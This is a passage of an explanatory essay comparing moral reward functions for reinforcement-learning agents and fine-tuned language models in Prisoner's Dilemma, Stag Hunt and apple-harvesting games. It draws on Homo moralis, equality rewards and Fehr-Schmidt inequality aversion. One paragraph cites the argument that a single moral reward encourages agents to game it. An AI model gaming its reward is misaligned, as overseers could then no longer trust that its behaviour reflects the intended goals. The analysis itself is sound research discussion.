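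For other payoffs, the agent cooperates with a cooperator if k > (T − R)/(T − P), and with a defector if k > (P − S)/(R − S). The table applies both thresholds to the games used for the kindness weight.

| T, R, P, S | Morality needed to cooperate with a cooperator | Morality needed to cooperate with a defector |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 (main Prisoner's Dilemma) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4, 5, 2, 1 (Stag Hunt) | none | 1/4 |
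| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

*Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* states that *Homo moralis* behaves selfishly in the Prisoner's Dilemma unless k is exactly 1, but the formula printed there implies otherwise. Mutual cooperation always has a higher payoff than mutual defection, so T − R is smaller than T − P. The first threshold is therefore below 1 in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

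In the Stag Hunt, k = 1/4 is enough to make *Homo moralis* willing to hunt alone, whereas an altruist needs a kindness weight of 1/2. The altruist's reward counts the 2 extra points that its cooperation gives a defector, while the reward of *Homo moralis* counts the 5 points it would earn if the other player hunted too, even when it knows that the other player won't.

This looks like a mistake about cause and effect. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) notes that the moral term has a similar effect to "magical thinking", the false belief that your choice influences the other person's. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) describes k as the probability with which the agent imagines each other player switching to its strategy. If the opponent were a copy of the agent with probability k, a selfish agent would maximise the same formula. This reading fits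 Alger and Weibull's proof that evolution leads to a k equal to the population's "assortativity", roughly how much more often individuals meet their own kind than chance would predict. When individuals meet at random, k is 0 and evolution favours selfishness.

An agent that applies the test to single moves therefore does well among copies of itself and badly among other kinds of agents. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) describes a learning algorithm that works this way. Each agent keeps Q-values only for the cases in which everyone makes the same move, and updates them only after such rounds. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, agents trained this way learned to always cooperate, while ordinary Q-learners learned to always defect.

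Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested groups of up to 200 agents that shared a simulated fishery. Agents that coordinated their exploration through a shared random seed kept the fishery alive for all 12 months and caught 120 tons each. Ordinary Q-learners emptied it in the first month. In groups of five, agents trained on the team's average reward caught almost as much with a suitable exploration rate, averaging 113 tons each, but divided the catch unequally.

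Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their agent neither detects nor punishes a defector. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, once an agent has finished training with its own kind, it values joint cooperation at 3/(1 − 0.90) = 30 and one round of joint defection followed by cooperation at 1 + 0.90 × 30 = 28. Playing against Always Defect changes neither value, so the agent keeps cooperating. It learns nothing from rounds in which it cooperates and the opponent defects, because the moves don't match, and when both defect, its new estimate is again 28.

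### Judging a whole strategy

The universal test gives a different result when the agent applies it to a strategy, which is a complete plan for responding to whatever happens. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, if everyone used Always Cooperate, everyone would earn 3 per round. If everyone used Tit for Tat, everyone would also earn 3, because nobody would defect first and the instruction to defect after a defection would never be used.

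The moral term is therefore the same for both strategies, so the agent's actual payoff decides between them. Against Always Defect, Always Cooperate earns 1 in every round, while Tit for Tat earns 1 in the first round and 2 in each later round. As long as k is below 1 and the agent thinks it may be facing Always Defect, it prefers Tit for Tat to Always Cooperate. *Kant-Q* cannot learn this preference because it has no Q-values for strategies. Bharadwaj and colleagues name universalising whole policies as the main open direction for their work.

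Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained a language model to reason about whole strategies. They used a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. The model has to state in advance what it would do as first mover, how it would reply to cooperation, and how it would reply to defection. It is equally likely to play either role.

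Lu and colleagues made two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by fine-tuning it, or training it further on examples. One version was meant to be selfish, and the other was meant to be a *Homo moralis* with k = 0.5. Each version was trained on 400 synthetic examples, which gave a set of payoffs, the best strategy under the intended utility function, and the reasoning behind it. In 320 of these, they chose payoffs for which the best strategy differed from that of other types of agent, such as altruists. The examples assumed that other players behave like average human subjects: 33% cooperate as first mover, 28% return cooperation, and 11% cooperate after a defection.

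The next table compares the strategy that maximises the moral utility function under these assumptions with what the moral version did in 50 sessions for each set of payoffs. Each cell lists the first move, the reply to cooperation and the reply to defection.

| T, R, P, S | Best strategy at k = 0.5 | How often the moral version cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 45, 15, 10 | Defect, defect, cooperate | 90%, 32%, 38% |
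| 90, 55, 20, 10 | Cooperate, defect, defect | 100%, 100%, 0% |
| 80, 65, 25, 20 | Cooperate, cooperate, defect | 100%, 100%, 0% |
| 90, 65, 25, 10 | Cooperate, cooperate, defect | 100%, 100%, 0% |

In two more sets, with R = 75 and P = 30, the best strategy and the model's choices were the same as in the last two rows. So in four of the six sets the model did exactly what the theory prescribes, which is also what Tit for Tat would do.

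The first row follows from the formula, odd as it looks. Taking turns at being exploited gives each player an average of (90 + 10)/2 = 50, more than the 45 from mutual cooperation. If everyone used the same strategy, the best one would have one player exploit the other, since each player is equally likely to be in either role. The model's choices for these payoffs were muddled, but in a variant of the test without identity cues, it picked the theoretical best strategy every time. In the second row, the best strategy beats the model's choice by only about 1% (41.4 against 41.0).

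These results are weaker evidence that the training created conditional cooperation, because GPT-4o already cooperated 97% of the time as first mover, 98% after cooperation and 2% after defection before fine-tuning. The clearest change in this game was that the moral version responded to the unusual payoffs in the first row, while the original model cooperated about as readily there as elsewhere. The original model's caution toward defectors also depended on the wording. When Lu and colleagues gave it the wording written for human subjects, it cooperated after a defection 95% of the time.

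Fine-tuning produced two distinct agents. The selfish version never returned cooperation, though it always cooperated as first mover, which was a poor choice given its stated expectations of others. When Lu and colleagues fitted a utility function to the moral version's choices across three games, they estimated k at 0.41, close to the intended 0.5. But the same fit gave a substantial weight of 0.44 to guilt about being ahead, which played no part in the training examples. The model may have learned to avoid coming out ahead as well as, or partly instead of, learning to choose by what would happen if everyone did the same.

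Being allowed to retaliate only partly protects an agent in a game this short. With payoffs of 80, 65, 25 and 20, and an opponent that defects in both roles, the moral version gets 20 when it moves first and 25 when it moves second, for an average of 22.5. It could have guaranteed 25 by always defecting, so it falls short by 2.5, half as much as an agent that always cooperates. In a long repeated game, the same strategy would fall short only in the first round.

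### Do these rewards deserve their names?

An agent's behaviour depends heavily on how the designer translates "duty" into a formula. The duty reward leaves the treatment of defectors open. The universal test requires cooperation with defectors if it is applied to single moves and k is high enough, but can favour retaliation if it is applied to whole strategies. The 2023 results therefore don't show that dutiful agents get exploited, let alone that Kantian ethics is naive.

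Kant also probably did not mean any of these. His test concerns the principle a person acts on, whereas *Homo moralis* adds up points. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* classes *Homo moralis* preferences as outcome-based when the payoffs are sums of money, and Kant thought outcomes could not make an act right.

Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that their agents "implement very simplified forms of ethical systems" and present them as a starting point. They note that norms such as punishing defectors by defecting remained to be tested. In their results, the agents named after utilitarianism, duty and kindness behaved identically with every learning opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the labels explain little about how the agents played.

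Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, object more broadly to this way of building moral agents. They argue that duties written as rules are brittle when a situation is ambiguous or changing, and that following them does not build lasting habits. They also argue that a single reward combines several moral considerations into one number, which hides the trade-offs between them and encourages agents to game the reward. They describe a virtue as a disposition that persists when the agent's incentives, partners or surroundings change.

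The kindness agent meets at most half of this standard. It cooperates with every partner, so it stays kind when its partner changes. But it cooperates because each act of cooperation earns 5 points, and Tennant and colleagues did not test whether it would stay kind if the points stopped. Ghasemi and Crowley propose "incentive-flip" tests for this, as well as tests that swap the agent's partner. Their paper is a critique and a research plan without experiments, and they leave open whether reinforcement learning can avoid reducing ethics to a single number.

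The objection is a good reason not to draw conclusions about moral philosophy from these games. It matters less to a designer choosing a reward, who needs to know what the formula makes the agent do, whatever it is called. But persistence matters to the designer too. An agent that always cooperates has a very stable disposition, and a selfish opponent can exploit it indefinitely.

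## Equality as the only goal

Rewarding an agent for cooperating makes it easy to exploit, and the duty reward protects it only if it happens to retaliate. Tennant and colleagues also tried a reward that has nothing to do with cooperation as such. The equality reward depends only on how close the two players' payoffs are in the current round. If the agent earns x and its opponent earns y, the agent receives

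1 − |x − y| / (x + y).

An agent whose only goal is equality is called "Virtue-equality", because fairness, like kindness, is treated as a virtue of character. Its reward is based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) uses a two-player version, in which the coefficient is the difference between the scores divided by twice their sum. It ranges from 0, when both players score the same, to 0.5, when one gets everything, so the equality reward is 1 minus twice the coefficient.

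### Why the two games look the same

| Agent's move, opponent's move | Payoffs, Prisoner's Dilemma | Payoffs, Stag Hunt | Equality reward, both games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 5, 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 0.4 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | 0.4 |
| Defect, defect | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1 |

When one player exploits the other, their payoffs differ by 3 and total 5, so the reward is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. When both make the same move, their payoffs are equal and the reward is 1. The two games differ only in the payoff for mutual cooperation, which doesn't affect the reward, so they are the same game for this agent.

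The agent does best by making the same move as its opponent. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating brings 0.4 + 0.6p on average and defecting brings 1 − 0.6p, so cooperating is better when p is above 1/2. The agent therefore defects against a defector and cooperates with any opponent it expects to cooperate more than half the time. This is a kind of conditional cooperation, although the formula has no term for reciprocity.

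An agent rewarded only for equality gets a reward of 0.4 whether it exploits the other player or is exploited. It defends itself only because, in these two games, the move that restores equality also raises its own payoff from 1 to 2. It also has no reason to prefer payoffs of 5 each to payoffs of 2 each. At a discount factor of 0.90, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth 1/(1 − 0.90) = 10 to it if they continue forever.

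When both agents are equality agents, swapping the labels "cooperate" and "defect" changes neither agent's reward. A pair that settles on matching moves should therefore settle on mutual defection about half the time.

Tit for Tat cannot correct this, because the agent can match Tit for Tat's move by repeating its own previous move. Tit for Tat punishes defection by defecting in return, but mutual defection gives the equality agent its maximum reward.

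### Results against each opponent

The table shows how runs ended in the 2023 study.

| Equality agent's opponent | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish learner | Mutual defection in 100% | Mutual cooperation in 45%, mutual defection in 42% |
| Another equality agent | Mutual defection in 50% | Mutual defection in 48% |
| Other moral agents | Equality agent exploits them in 15–20% | Mutual cooperation in 83%, equality agent exploits them in 13% |
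| Always Defect | Mutual defection in 100% | Mutual defection in 100% |
| Tit for Tat | Mutual defection in 50% | Mutual defection in 50%, mutual cooperation in 50% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, equality was the only moral reward that protected an agent from the selfish learner. Both players ended on 2 points per round, the same as a second selfish learner would have earned in the agent's place.

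The protection helps less in the Stag Hunt, where the selfish learner often cooperated with the kind agents. If the learner cooperates with a kind agent in 57% of runs and exploits it in the other 43%, the kind agent averages 3.28 points in the last round. The equality agent averages between 3.22 and 3.61, depending on which player defected in the 13% of runs that ended unequally. So the selfish learner exploits the equality agent much less often, but the equality agent may not earn much more.

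Pairs of equality agents behaved as the symmetry argument predicts. The difference between 50% and 48% is well within chance, as it should be if the two games are the same for them. Pairs of selfish learners defected on each other in only 36% of Stag Hunt runs, so the agents built for fairness seem to have done worse with each other than selfish ones did. (With 100 runs of each, some of that 12-point difference could be luck.)

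Against the random player, the equality agent earns an average reward of 0.7 whichever move it makes, and it played randomly. If the two players' moves are independent, the random player exploits it in a quarter of rounds, compared with half for an agent that always cooperates.

With exploration fixed at 5% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of equality agents ended in each of the four combinations of moves about a quarter of the time. About half the pairs therefore ended with unequal payoffs, the only outcomes this reward discourages. Tennant and colleagues found that the equality reward produced less equality than the other moral rewards even with the usual exploration schedule. Two agents that always cooperate earn equal payoffs even if neither aims at equality.

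### Exploiting kind partners while still learning

It seems odd at first that the equality agent exploits other moral agents. A kind partner always cooperates once trained, so the equality agent would get a reward of 1 per round for cooperating but gets only 0.4 for defecting.

Tennant and colleagues looked at the last 20 moves of each Prisoner's Dilemma run between the equality agent and the total-payoff agent. In 9% of runs, the equality agent defected every time. In another 11%, it switched between cooperating and defecting after rounds of mutual cooperation.

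The Q-values in some runs had not settled after 10,000 rounds. When Tennant and colleagues extended training to 50,000 rounds, with exploration falling to zero over the longer period, the equality agent cooperated with the total-payoff, duty and kindness agents in every run. They do not report the same result for selfish learners or other equality agents. More training should not help two equality agents that have settled on mutual defection, because they already receive the highest reward available.

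The learning is probably slow because each mistake barely lowers the Q-value for defecting. As with selfish learners in the Stag Hunt, chance outcomes in the random opening phase can leave defecting with the highest Q-value. Each further exploitation still brings a positive reward. Suppose the Q-value for defecting is 5 and is also the highest in the next state. The new estimate is 0.4 + 0.90 × 5 = 4.9, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the Q-value falls by just 0.001.

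This matters if a designer deploys an agent before it has finished learning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a kind partner loses 2 points each time the agent exploits it, even if the agent would eventually have learned to cooperate. The failures appeared with partners that were learning at the same time. A designer would not have found the problem by reading the reward formula, because it favours cooperating with cooperators. Training the agent against Always Cooperate would not have revealed it either, because the equality agent learned to cooperate with that opponent within the usual 10,000 rounds.

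Switching off learning at deployment could turn a temporary mistake into a permanent policy. Leaving it on lets the agent correct itself, but slowly, and its partners get lower payoffs in the meantime. One alternative, which Tennant and colleagues did not try, would be to train the agent first against a mixture of constant cooperators and constant defectors. The best response to that mixture is to copy the opponent's last move, so the agent should learn something close to Tit for Tat.

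### Equality by making everyone worse off

More training cannot make an agent prefer good equal outcomes to bad ones if equality is its only goal. Moral philosophers have studied the same problem in theories of justice. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, calls people who care only about equality "Pure Egalitarians". He points out that believing inequality is bad does not, by itself, give them a reason to think it worse for everyone to be equally badly off than equally well off.

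One of his examples compares a population in which everyone is at level 150 with one in which half are at 199 and half at 200. A pure egalitarian prefers the first. The equality reward is also higher in the first case, at 1 for two players with 150 each and about 0.997 for players with 199 and 200. An agent with this reward would lower its own score by 49 points and the other player's by 50 to close a gap of one point.

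Parfit's "Levelling Down Objection" goes further. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it must be an improvement in at least one way, however it happens. Blinding everyone who can see would remove the inequality between the sighted and the blind without helping anyone. Many people find it impossible to believe that this would be better in any way.

The Volunteer's Dilemma, the third game in the 2023 study, gives a true case of levelling down in this sense. Each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 2. An agent that defects against Always Defect therefore lowers its own payoff from 2 to 1 and its opponent's from 5 to 1, but raises its equality reward from about 0.57 to 1. Defecting against a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not levelling down, because it raises the worse-off player's payoff from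 1 to 2.

The equality agent did this in every run. It could have guaranteed itself 2 per round by always cooperating, so it fell 1 short of its security payoff. Its reward led to this loss, although the same reward had protected it in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The results show little sign that levelling down works as a punishment that teaches opponents to cooperate. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the selfish learner reached mutual cooperation with the equality agent in 34% of runs, compared with over 40% for the other moral agents, which never punished it this way.

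Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, defends the view that equality is valuable in itself. He argues that the levelling down objection relies on an assumption he calls "the Slogan", which says that one situation cannot be better or worse than another unless it is better or worse for someone. He thinks we should reject the Slogan because it conflicts with other things we believe, such as that making wicked people better off than they deserve can seem unjust even though it may harm nobody. If an outcome can be worse in one respect without being worse for anyone, it can also be better in one respect without benefiting anyone.

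Others have defended the objection against this reply. *Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan* argues that freedom, virtue and rights, unlike equality of outcome, can all make sense in terms of how they affect people. *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism* (2001) argues that the objection can rest on a principle other than the Slogan.

A designer can reject equality as an agent's only goal without settling this dispute. Temkin would not blind anyone to make people equal: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." His defence works only if people's welfare also counts, and the equality reward has no term for welfare. Adding even a small weight on the total payoff would make the agent prefer 3 each to 2 each.

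It is harder to say how much equality can count in such a mixture. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the additive measure of the badness of inequality*, compares two people at levels 2 and 1 with two people at level 1. To prefer the first pair, we must count a one-unit gap as less bad than the loss of one unit of well-being. If we add up the gaps between every pair of people, this limit becomes severe in large groups. One person at 2 and 99 people at 1 make 99 one-unit gaps, and if we would not take a unit from the one person to remove them, all 99 gaps together must count as less bad than the loss of that unit. Gustafsson notes that the Gini coefficient, on which the equality reward is based, avoids this problem with large groups.

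Parfit suggests two ways to keep much of equality's appeal without levelling down. One is to hold that we have reason to remove an inequality only when doing so helps those who are worse off. An agent that followed this rule would defect against Always Defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, raising its own payoff from 1 to 2, but would cooperate with it in the Volunteer's Dilemma. The other is to drop equality and hold that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, which Parfit calls the Priority View. The logarithmic reward of Xu and colleagues works similarly, ranking 3 each above 2 each, and being exploited in the Volunteer's Dilemma above mutual defection.

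Levelling down also occurs in systems that make decisions about people. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many methods for making such systems fair measure only the gap between groups. A cancer-screening system can then become "fairer" by missing more cancers in the group it used to serve well. They propose setting a minimum level of performance for every group instead. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a minimum of 2 points for each player would rule out mutual defection, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma the designer would have to set the minimum above 2.

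### When one player starts with an advantage

Matching the opponent's move produces equality only if the game treats both players alike. Suppose one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 2 extra points in every outcome. If the other player is an equality agent, it earns a higher reward by defecting against a cooperator. Under mutual cooperation it gets 3 points and its opponent gets 5, for a reward of 0.75. If it defects, it gets 4 and its opponent gets 3, for a reward of about 0.86. It also defects against a defector, as it does in the symmetric game.

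In the advantaged position, the equality agent cooperates with everyone. Cooperating with a defector gives the agent 3 points and the defector 4, which is more equal than the 4 and 2 they would get if the agent defected. A selfish opponent could therefore exploit it in every round, leaving it 1 point short of what it could guarantee itself by defecting. The bonus removes the agent's protection against selfish opponents even though it changes nobody's selfish incentives.

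*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in experiments with learning agents. In one game, ten agents gathered apples that grew back only if they left enough nearby. They could also "zap" one another, which removed the target from the game for 25 steps. Five agents earned 0.5 per apple and the other five earned 1.5. Each agent's reward was its own score minus a penalty that was smallest when its recent score equalled the others' average. Both groups zapped equally often, but the low earners aimed at the high earners, since removing them narrowed the gap.

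Their remedy is to rescale each agent's score to the range between the lowest and highest scores it has reached before comparing the agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus, this would cancel the 2 extra points, so the equality agent would go back to matching its opponent's moves and being indifferent between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

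## Inequality aversion with separate weights for envy and guilt

The equality reward ignores how many points the agent earns, and it penalises being ahead exactly as much as being behind. The best-known model of fairness in economics changes both. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, assume that a player who earns x while the other player earns y values the outcome at

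x − a · max(y − x, 0) − g · max(x − y, 0).

A player's utility is its own payoff, minus an envy weight a for each point it is behind the other player or a guilt weight g for each point it is ahead. A selfish player has a = g = 0. Fehr and Schmidt assume that 0 ≤ g < 1 and a ≥ g. A player with g = 0.5 who is well ahead doesn't care whether it keeps a dollar or gives it to the other player. With g = 1, it would be willing to throw a dollar away to reduce its lead, which they consider implausible. They set no upper limit on a. A player who is behind will give up one dollar if this costs the other player at least (1 + a)/a dollars, which is $3 for a = 0.5 and $1.25 for a = 4.

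Rearranging the formula shows that an inequality-averse player, unlike one with a fixed kindness weight, is kind when ahead and spiteful when behind. When ahead, it values the outcome at (1 − g)x + gy, which is equivalent to a kindness weight of g/(1 − g). When behind, it values the outcome at (1 + a)x − ay, which is equivalent to a negative kindness weight of −a/(1 + a).

### How guilt turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt

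| Agent's move, opponent's move | Value in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Value in the Stag Hunt | Values with a = 0.5, g = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 5 | 3 or 5 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1 − 3a | 1 − 3a | −0.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 − 3g | 4 − 3g | 2.8 |
| Defect, defect | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent does at least as well by cooperating if 3 ≥ 4 − 3g, that is, if g ≥ 1/3. For two agents with this much guilt, the game becomes a Stag Hunt once payoffs are adjusted for envy and guilt. They can sustain mutual cooperation even in a single round, but mutual defection also remains stable, because a lone cooperator gets 1 − 3a, which is at most 1, while defecting too would give 2.

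No kindness weight can make an agent cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors in this game, because the threshold for cooperating is w = 1/2 against both. A guilt weight of 1/3 is equivalent to w = 1/2, but it applies only when the agent is ahead or level. Against a defector, the agent is behind if it cooperates and level if it defects, so guilt gives it no reason to cooperate.

If only one player has enough guilt, mutual defection is the only stable outcome. The selfish player defects whatever happens, and the other prefers to defect in return. The agent doesn't need envy for this, since 2 is already better than 1. Its guilt becomes useful if the selfish player moves first and the agent sees the move before replying. The agent then returns cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection, so the selfish player earns 3 by cooperating and only 2 by defecting. Fehr and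 Schmidt cite two experiments in which people moving first in such a game cooperated much more often than people moving simultaneously. (In repeated games, guilt also lowers the patience that cooperation requires.)

Suppose the players move simultaneously and the agent, with a = 0.5 and g = 0.4, expects the other player to cooperate with probability p. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is worth 3p − 0.5(1 − p) = 3.5p − 0.5, and defecting is worth 2.8p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.8p. Cooperating is better only if p is above 2.5/2.7, or about 0.93. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating is worth 5.5p − 0.5 and the value of defecting is unchanged, so the threshold is 2.5/4.7, or about 0.53.

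For any weights, the agent cooperates if

- p > (1 + 3a)/(3a + 3g) in the Prisoner's Dilemma, provided g is above 1/3;
- p > (1 + 3a)/(2 + 3a + 3g) in the Stag Hunt.

A selfish player in the Stag Hunt needs p above 0.5 to hunt the stag. An inequality-averse player needs a higher p if its envy exceeds its guilt, and a lower one if the reverse is true. A fair agent can therefore be less willing to hunt the stag than a selfish one.

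### Envy buys safety at the cost of trust

The next table keeps the guilt weight at 0.4 and varies the envy weight. If the agent always cooperates and its opponent cooperates with probability p, the opponent earns on average 3(1 − p) more points per round than the agent. The last two columns give this gap at the threshold, which is the largest gap the agent will knowingly accept.

| Envy weight a | Threshold, Prisoner's Dilemma | Threshold, Stag Hunt | Largest gap, Prisoner's Dilemma | Largest gap, Stag Hunt |
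|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 2.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.43 |

Envy reduces the gap, but the agent was already at little risk of a shortfall. Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns 1 + 2p points, which is at least the security payoff of 2 whenever p is at least 1/2. If a is at least g, the threshold is above 1/2, so an agent with accurate expectations never accepts less than its security payoff. If its expectations are wrong, more envy gives it a larger margin for error.

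However, a very envious agent will cooperate only if it is almost certain that its partner will too. This could be a serious problem for agents that learn by trial and error from a random start. While its partner is still moving at random, an agent with a = 0.5 and g = 0.4 gets an average reward of 2.4 for defecting in either game. Cooperating gives it 1.25 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2.25 in the Stag Hunt. Tennant and colleagues did not test this reward, but with their exploration schedule, two such agents would probably end up defecting on each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma and perhaps in the Stag Hunt too. An agent would favour cooperating with a random partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if its guilt weight were above a + 2/3, which Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions rule out.

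### How this differs from rewarding equality alone

Unlike the equality agent, the inequality-averse agent prefers 3 points each to 2 points each. With the example's weights, it also values exploiting (2.8) above being exploited (−0.5). It also has a lower threshold in the Stag Hunt than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because its reward includes the Stag Hunt's higher payoff for mutual cooperation.

Counting its own payoff makes the agent much less willing to level down. In Parfit's example, it would choose 150 points each over 199 for itself and 200 for the other player only if its envy weight were above 49.

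A smaller envy weight is enough to make an agent level down when doing so loses it few points. Against a defector in the Volunteer's Dilemma, cooperating (2 points to the defector's 5) is worth 2 − 3a to the agent and defecting (1 point each) is worth 1, so it defects if a is above 1/3. An agent with a = 0.5 therefore ends up 1 point short of its security payoff, just as the equality agent did. Envy makes an agent safer in the Prisoner's Dilemma because defecting against a defector also raises its own payoff, but it harms the agent in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

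A built-in advantage for one player causes different problems for inequality-averse agents than for the equality agent. Suppose again that one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 2 extra points in every outcome. An inequality-averse agent with the advantage defects against defectors for any weights that Fehr and Schmidt allow, whereas the equality agent let itself be exploited. But an agent without the advantage values mutual cooperation at 3 − 2a and exploiting its partner at 4 − g. It would cooperate only if g were at least 1 + 2a, which is impossible because g is always below 1. Fehr and Schmidt similarly predicted that groups cannot sustain cooperation if a game is asymmetric enough, even if their members can punish each other.

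### Free riders and fines in larger groups

Fehr and Schmidt also worked out what happens when a group can contribute to a common pool. Suppose each point contributed returns 2/3 of a point to every member. (With two players who can each contribute 3 points or nothing, this has the same incentives as the main Prisoner's Dilemma.) An inequality-averse member goes on contributing only if the share of free riders among the others is below

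(3g − 1)/(3a + 3g),

which is exactly 1 minus the threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With a = 0.5 and g = 0.4 this is 7.4%, so one committed free rider ends cooperation in any group of fewer than 15. Without envy the limit is 1/6, and one free rider ends cooperation in any group of six or fewer.

The effect of envy reverses if members can pay to punish each other. A sufficiently envious member will pay to reduce a free rider's lead. Fehr and Schmidt show that one such member may be enough to keep everyone contributing, because the others can foresee the punishment. In the experiments they reviewed, 73% of people contributed nothing in the final round when punishment wasn't possible. In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter that allowed punishment, about 80% contributed everything.

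### Guilt and envy in deep reinforcement learning

In 2018, researchers at DeepMind took these ideas from one-shot games into simulated worlds. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave the two penalties to agents trained with deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks take the place of the table of Q-values. In these worlds cooperation is no longer a single move, and the players' rewards arrive at different times. An agent that compared rewards step by step would feel behind whenever somebody else ate an apple, even if it had just eaten one itself. Hughes and colleagues therefore had the agents compare a running score, the smoothed reward:

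e(t) = γλ · e(t − 1) + r(t).

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ is a second setting that controls how quickly old rewards fade. A reward from k steps ago counts for (γλ)ᵏ of its original value. At each step, agent i in a group of N receives

rᵢ − a/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − g/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over all the other agents j. Every agent can see everyone's smoothed reward at every step.

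Groups of five agents played two games in which each agent saw only a 15 × 15 window of the map around it. In both games, an apple was worth 1 point, and an agent could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if the agents keep a separate river clean. On each step, waste appears with probability 0.5 until it covers 40% of the river, and at that level no apples grow. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent that goes to clean must leave the apples to the others. The river starts fully polluted, so no apples grow until an agent cleans it.

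In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. On each step, an empty spot regrows an apple with probability 0.05 if three or more apples are nearby, 0.02 if two are, and 0.005 if one is. If an agent takes the last apples in a patch, none grow back there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode.

Guilty agents largely solved Cleanup. In groups of five, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste and the group collected many apples. Envy did not help, since fining a free rider doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little even when all five agents had it. Envy helped much more, and a single envious agent among five was enough. It fined the agents that overharvested, which made them hold back. Hughes and colleagues call this cooperation "grossly inefficient", however, because the fines took away much of what the group gained. These results agree fairly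 well with Fehr and Schmidt's theory, in which one enforcer can be enough but one free rider can undo the cooperation of a group that cannot punish.

Their strongest results came with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. These weights are not comparable with the thresholds above, because the smoothed reward adds up rewards from many steps. If γλ were 0.95, a steady lead of 1 point per step would build up to a lead of 20, and a guilt weight of 0.05 would then subtract 1 point from the agent's reward on every step.

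Part of the benefit may have little to do with fairness. Overharvesting is rewarded immediately but does its damage much later, so the connection is hard to learn. The penalties arrive at once and act as an early warning. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup, its benefit disappeared, and the envy penalty in Harvest also had to coincide with the overharvesting to work. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no delay between a move and its payoff, so these results do not show that the same penalties would help learners there.

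Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that "our guilty agents are quite exploitable". They base this on the finding that guilt produced cooperation only when the whole group had it, and they did not report how much a guilty agent loses to a selfish one. Under the formula, the loss may not last, since an agent that has fallen behind feels no guilt and maximises only its own reward. More likely, the guilty agents stop cleaning and everyone goes without apples. Hughes and colleagues also built small two-player games in which agents could press a button to redistribute apples. Guilty agents gave away their own apples, and envious ones destroyed a richer player's apples without gaining any.

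### Later tests of the same agents

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) retested the 2018 design with a newer learning algorithm and a full view of the map, and the design did much worse. In Cleanup, agents with a strong guilt weight stopped eating. An agent that has just eaten an apple looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner too. In Commons Harvest, a version of Harvest with seven agents, the agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and their total score averaged −1,935. Each hit takes a total of 51 points from the two agents involved, so this average implies about 38 hits per episode if they ate little and rarely missed. All seven agents had the envy penalty, so many more had a reason to fire than in 2018, when one envious agent in five had been enough.

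Mohamed and colleagues propose a version with two changes. First, the agents no longer see each other's rewards. Instead, each learns to predict its own reward and applies that prediction to what it sees the others doing. Second, the version adds an estimate of how well each agent is placed to do in future, so that agents who clean no longer appear worse off. In Cleanup, all five agents then did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples, roughly 270 each. Their total was about 12% below that of the most productive group in the study, whose agents were rewarded for the others' gains. In that group, however, the two poorest members did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Cooperation among the inequality-averse agents collapsed with a 15 × 15 window like the one used in 2018, because the estimates of the future compared agents in different parts of the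 map and produced gaps that did not exist.

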